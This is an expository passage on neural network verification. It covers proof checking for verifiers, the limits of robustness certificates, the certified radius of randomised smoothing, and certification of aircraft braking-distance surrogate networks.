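A verifier can catch some of its own bugs by running the network on sample inputs and checking that the values lie within its computed bounds. ACT, one of the 2026 entrants, does this. In the two-neuron example, if a bug gave a₁ the bounds [0, 1], running the network at the corner (1, 1), where a₁ is 2, would reveal it. Sampling will probably miss an error that affects only a few inputs.

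### Proofs that a second program can check

A more reliable remedy is to have the verifier write down its proof and a much simpler program check it. In the two-neuron example, consider the case where both ReLUs are active. The rival's score is then 2x₁, so a counterexample would need

2x₁ ≥ 2.5, while the ball requires x₁ ≤ 1.

Doubling the second inequality and adding it to the first gives 2 ≥ 2.5, which is impossible, so the multipliers 1 and 2 are a complete proof for this case. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. A full proof is a tree of case splits with a list of multipliers for each final case. The checker only has to confirm that the final cases cover every possibility and that the multipliers produce a contradiction in each one.

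Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker of this kind for Marabou's proofs and proved the checker correct in Imandra, a system for machine-checked mathematics. A checker that uses exact fractions cannot accept a false proof because of rounding errors in the verifier. The proofs may be very long, however, because they need multipliers for every final case, and a hard problem can have millions of them.

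Developers can also prove parts of the verifier correct in advance. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for the part of the VeRAPAk verifier that divides the input region. These methods protect against bugs but not against wrong assumptions. The certifier that Murray refuted had already been formally verified, and its proof was correct, but the proof assumed that the network computes with real numbers.

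### What the specification leaves out

A robustness certificate covers one input, one radius and one kind of perturbation. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness this narrow does not imply security, and that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections.

Cullen and colleagues' main objection is that a certificate does not show that the predicted class is correct. Researchers measure certified accuracy on labelled test images, so they can discard wrong predictions. A deployed classifier receives images without labels, and a certificate for one of them only shows that nearby images get the same class. The image may already be an adversarial example. They conclude that a certificate alone cannot distinguish clean inputs from attacked ones.

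That is true, but a certificate still rules out some successful attacks. If a verifier certifies a received image at radius ε, and an attacker made that image by changing an original by at most ε, then the original lies in the certified ball. The network would have given the original the same class, so the attack did not change the classification. A successful attack can therefore receive a certificate only if the attacker moved the image farther than the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against attackers who stay within the radius. The disagreement is over whether real attackers would stay within it when nothing forces them to.

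Attackers can also choose a kind of change that the certificate doesn't cover. A certificate for an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 covers changes of up to 2/255 in all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image at once, but not a change of 3/255 in just one of them, which would be harder to see. A certificate for Euclidean radius r in d dimensions covers ℓ∞ changes only up to r/√d, so a Euclidean radius of 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 image guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.3/255. Neither certificate normally covers a rotation, which a verifier has to encode separately, as Singh and colleagues did for DeepPoly.

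Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, because a certified radius shows them where not to search. They recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This restriction matters mostly for attackers who can query the model but lack its weights, since anyone with the weights can run a verifier to compute the certificates.

They accept the reply that a partial guarantee is better than none, but expect people to overestimate the protection, and compare this with privacy guarantees that companies may use as advertising. This prediction about users is an empirical claim, so it is less certain than the points about labels and distances, which follow from the definition of a certificate. Those points are reasons not to call a certified classifier secure, but they are much weaker objections to using a certificate where physics or engineering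 limits how far an input can vary, such as for a sensor with a known maximum error.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a different guarantee and does not analyse the network's layers. It turns a base classifier into a smoothed one, which adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input and returns the class the base classifier chooses most often.

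Random tests are much more informative about a smoothed classifier than about an ordinary one. Moving the input slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the share of each class can only change gradually. If the most common class has probability at least p₁ and every other class at most p₂, the prediction stays the same within a Euclidean distance of

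r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. For example, with σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −1.28, so the radius is 0.64.

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the method estimates them from samples and uses confidence bounds. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being false even if everything works as intended. The number of samples needed grows quickly with the radius. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same class, then p₁ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies in agreement, the radius rises only to 3.81σ.

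Unlike bound propagation, smoothing works with almost any architecture, as Cullen and colleagues note, since it changes only what happens before the input layer and after the output layer. But the guarantee holds only for the smoothed classifier, not for the base network alone, and each smoothed prediction requires running the network many times.

### Estimating an aircraft's braking distance

Some specifications come from the task itself rather than from an artificial ball around a test image. When an aircraft approaches a runway, an onboard system can estimate its braking distance and warn the pilot to go around if the runway is too short. The reference models for this calculation take too much time and computing power to run on board, so engineers train a small network, called a surrogate, to approximate them.

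Underestimating the distance is dangerous, while overestimating it leads at worst to an unnecessary go-around. The surrogate should therefore never return less than the reference model for any input in the operating range. Slides from Airbus describe training such a network and checking this requirement on test data, which does not cover untested inputs. *A High Probability Safety Guarantee for Shifted Neural Network Surrogates* (Ducoffe, Gerchinovitz and Sen Gupta, 2020) derives probabilistic bounds for surrogates whose estimates are shifted upwards.

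Abstract interpretation can cover the whole input range. Urban's *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* gives an example using a toy network with 12 ReLUs and six inputs (weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and slope). The specification requires the estimated distance to stay below a runway length of 2,500 whenever all the rescaled inputs lie between −1 and 1. A box analysis puts the estimate between 0 and about 5,586, so it cannot prove that the network meets the specification.

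Urban also considers a property that compares pairs of runs. Two runs that differ only in one chosen input must reach the same decision on whether to land or go around. The analysis halves the input ranges until each piece is simple enough to settle or reaches a minimum width. With a minimum width of 1, half the full range, boxes covered 46.9% of the input space and DeepPoly covered 68.8%. Splitting the inputs with the largest coefficients in DeepPoly's linear bounds raised DeepPoly's coverage to 87.5%. With a minimum width of 0.5, DeepPoly covered the whole input space in under three seconds, while boxes took up to 65 seconds and covered at most 84.4%.

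Because the network has only six inputs, the analysis can cover the entire operating range. The result therefore applies to every landing in that range, rather than only to landings similar to a few test cases.

Rounding still matters here because it can affect another sensible requirement, monotonicity, for example that a faster aircraft never gets a shorter estimate. According to Airbus's slides, SCADE, a tool for developing safety-critical software, often uses the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|). This function never decreases over the real numbers, but Manino and colleagues show that it can in single precision, where raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. An engineer can allow for errors this small by adding a safety margin to the specification, but first has to prove that later layers do not amplify them beyond that margin.
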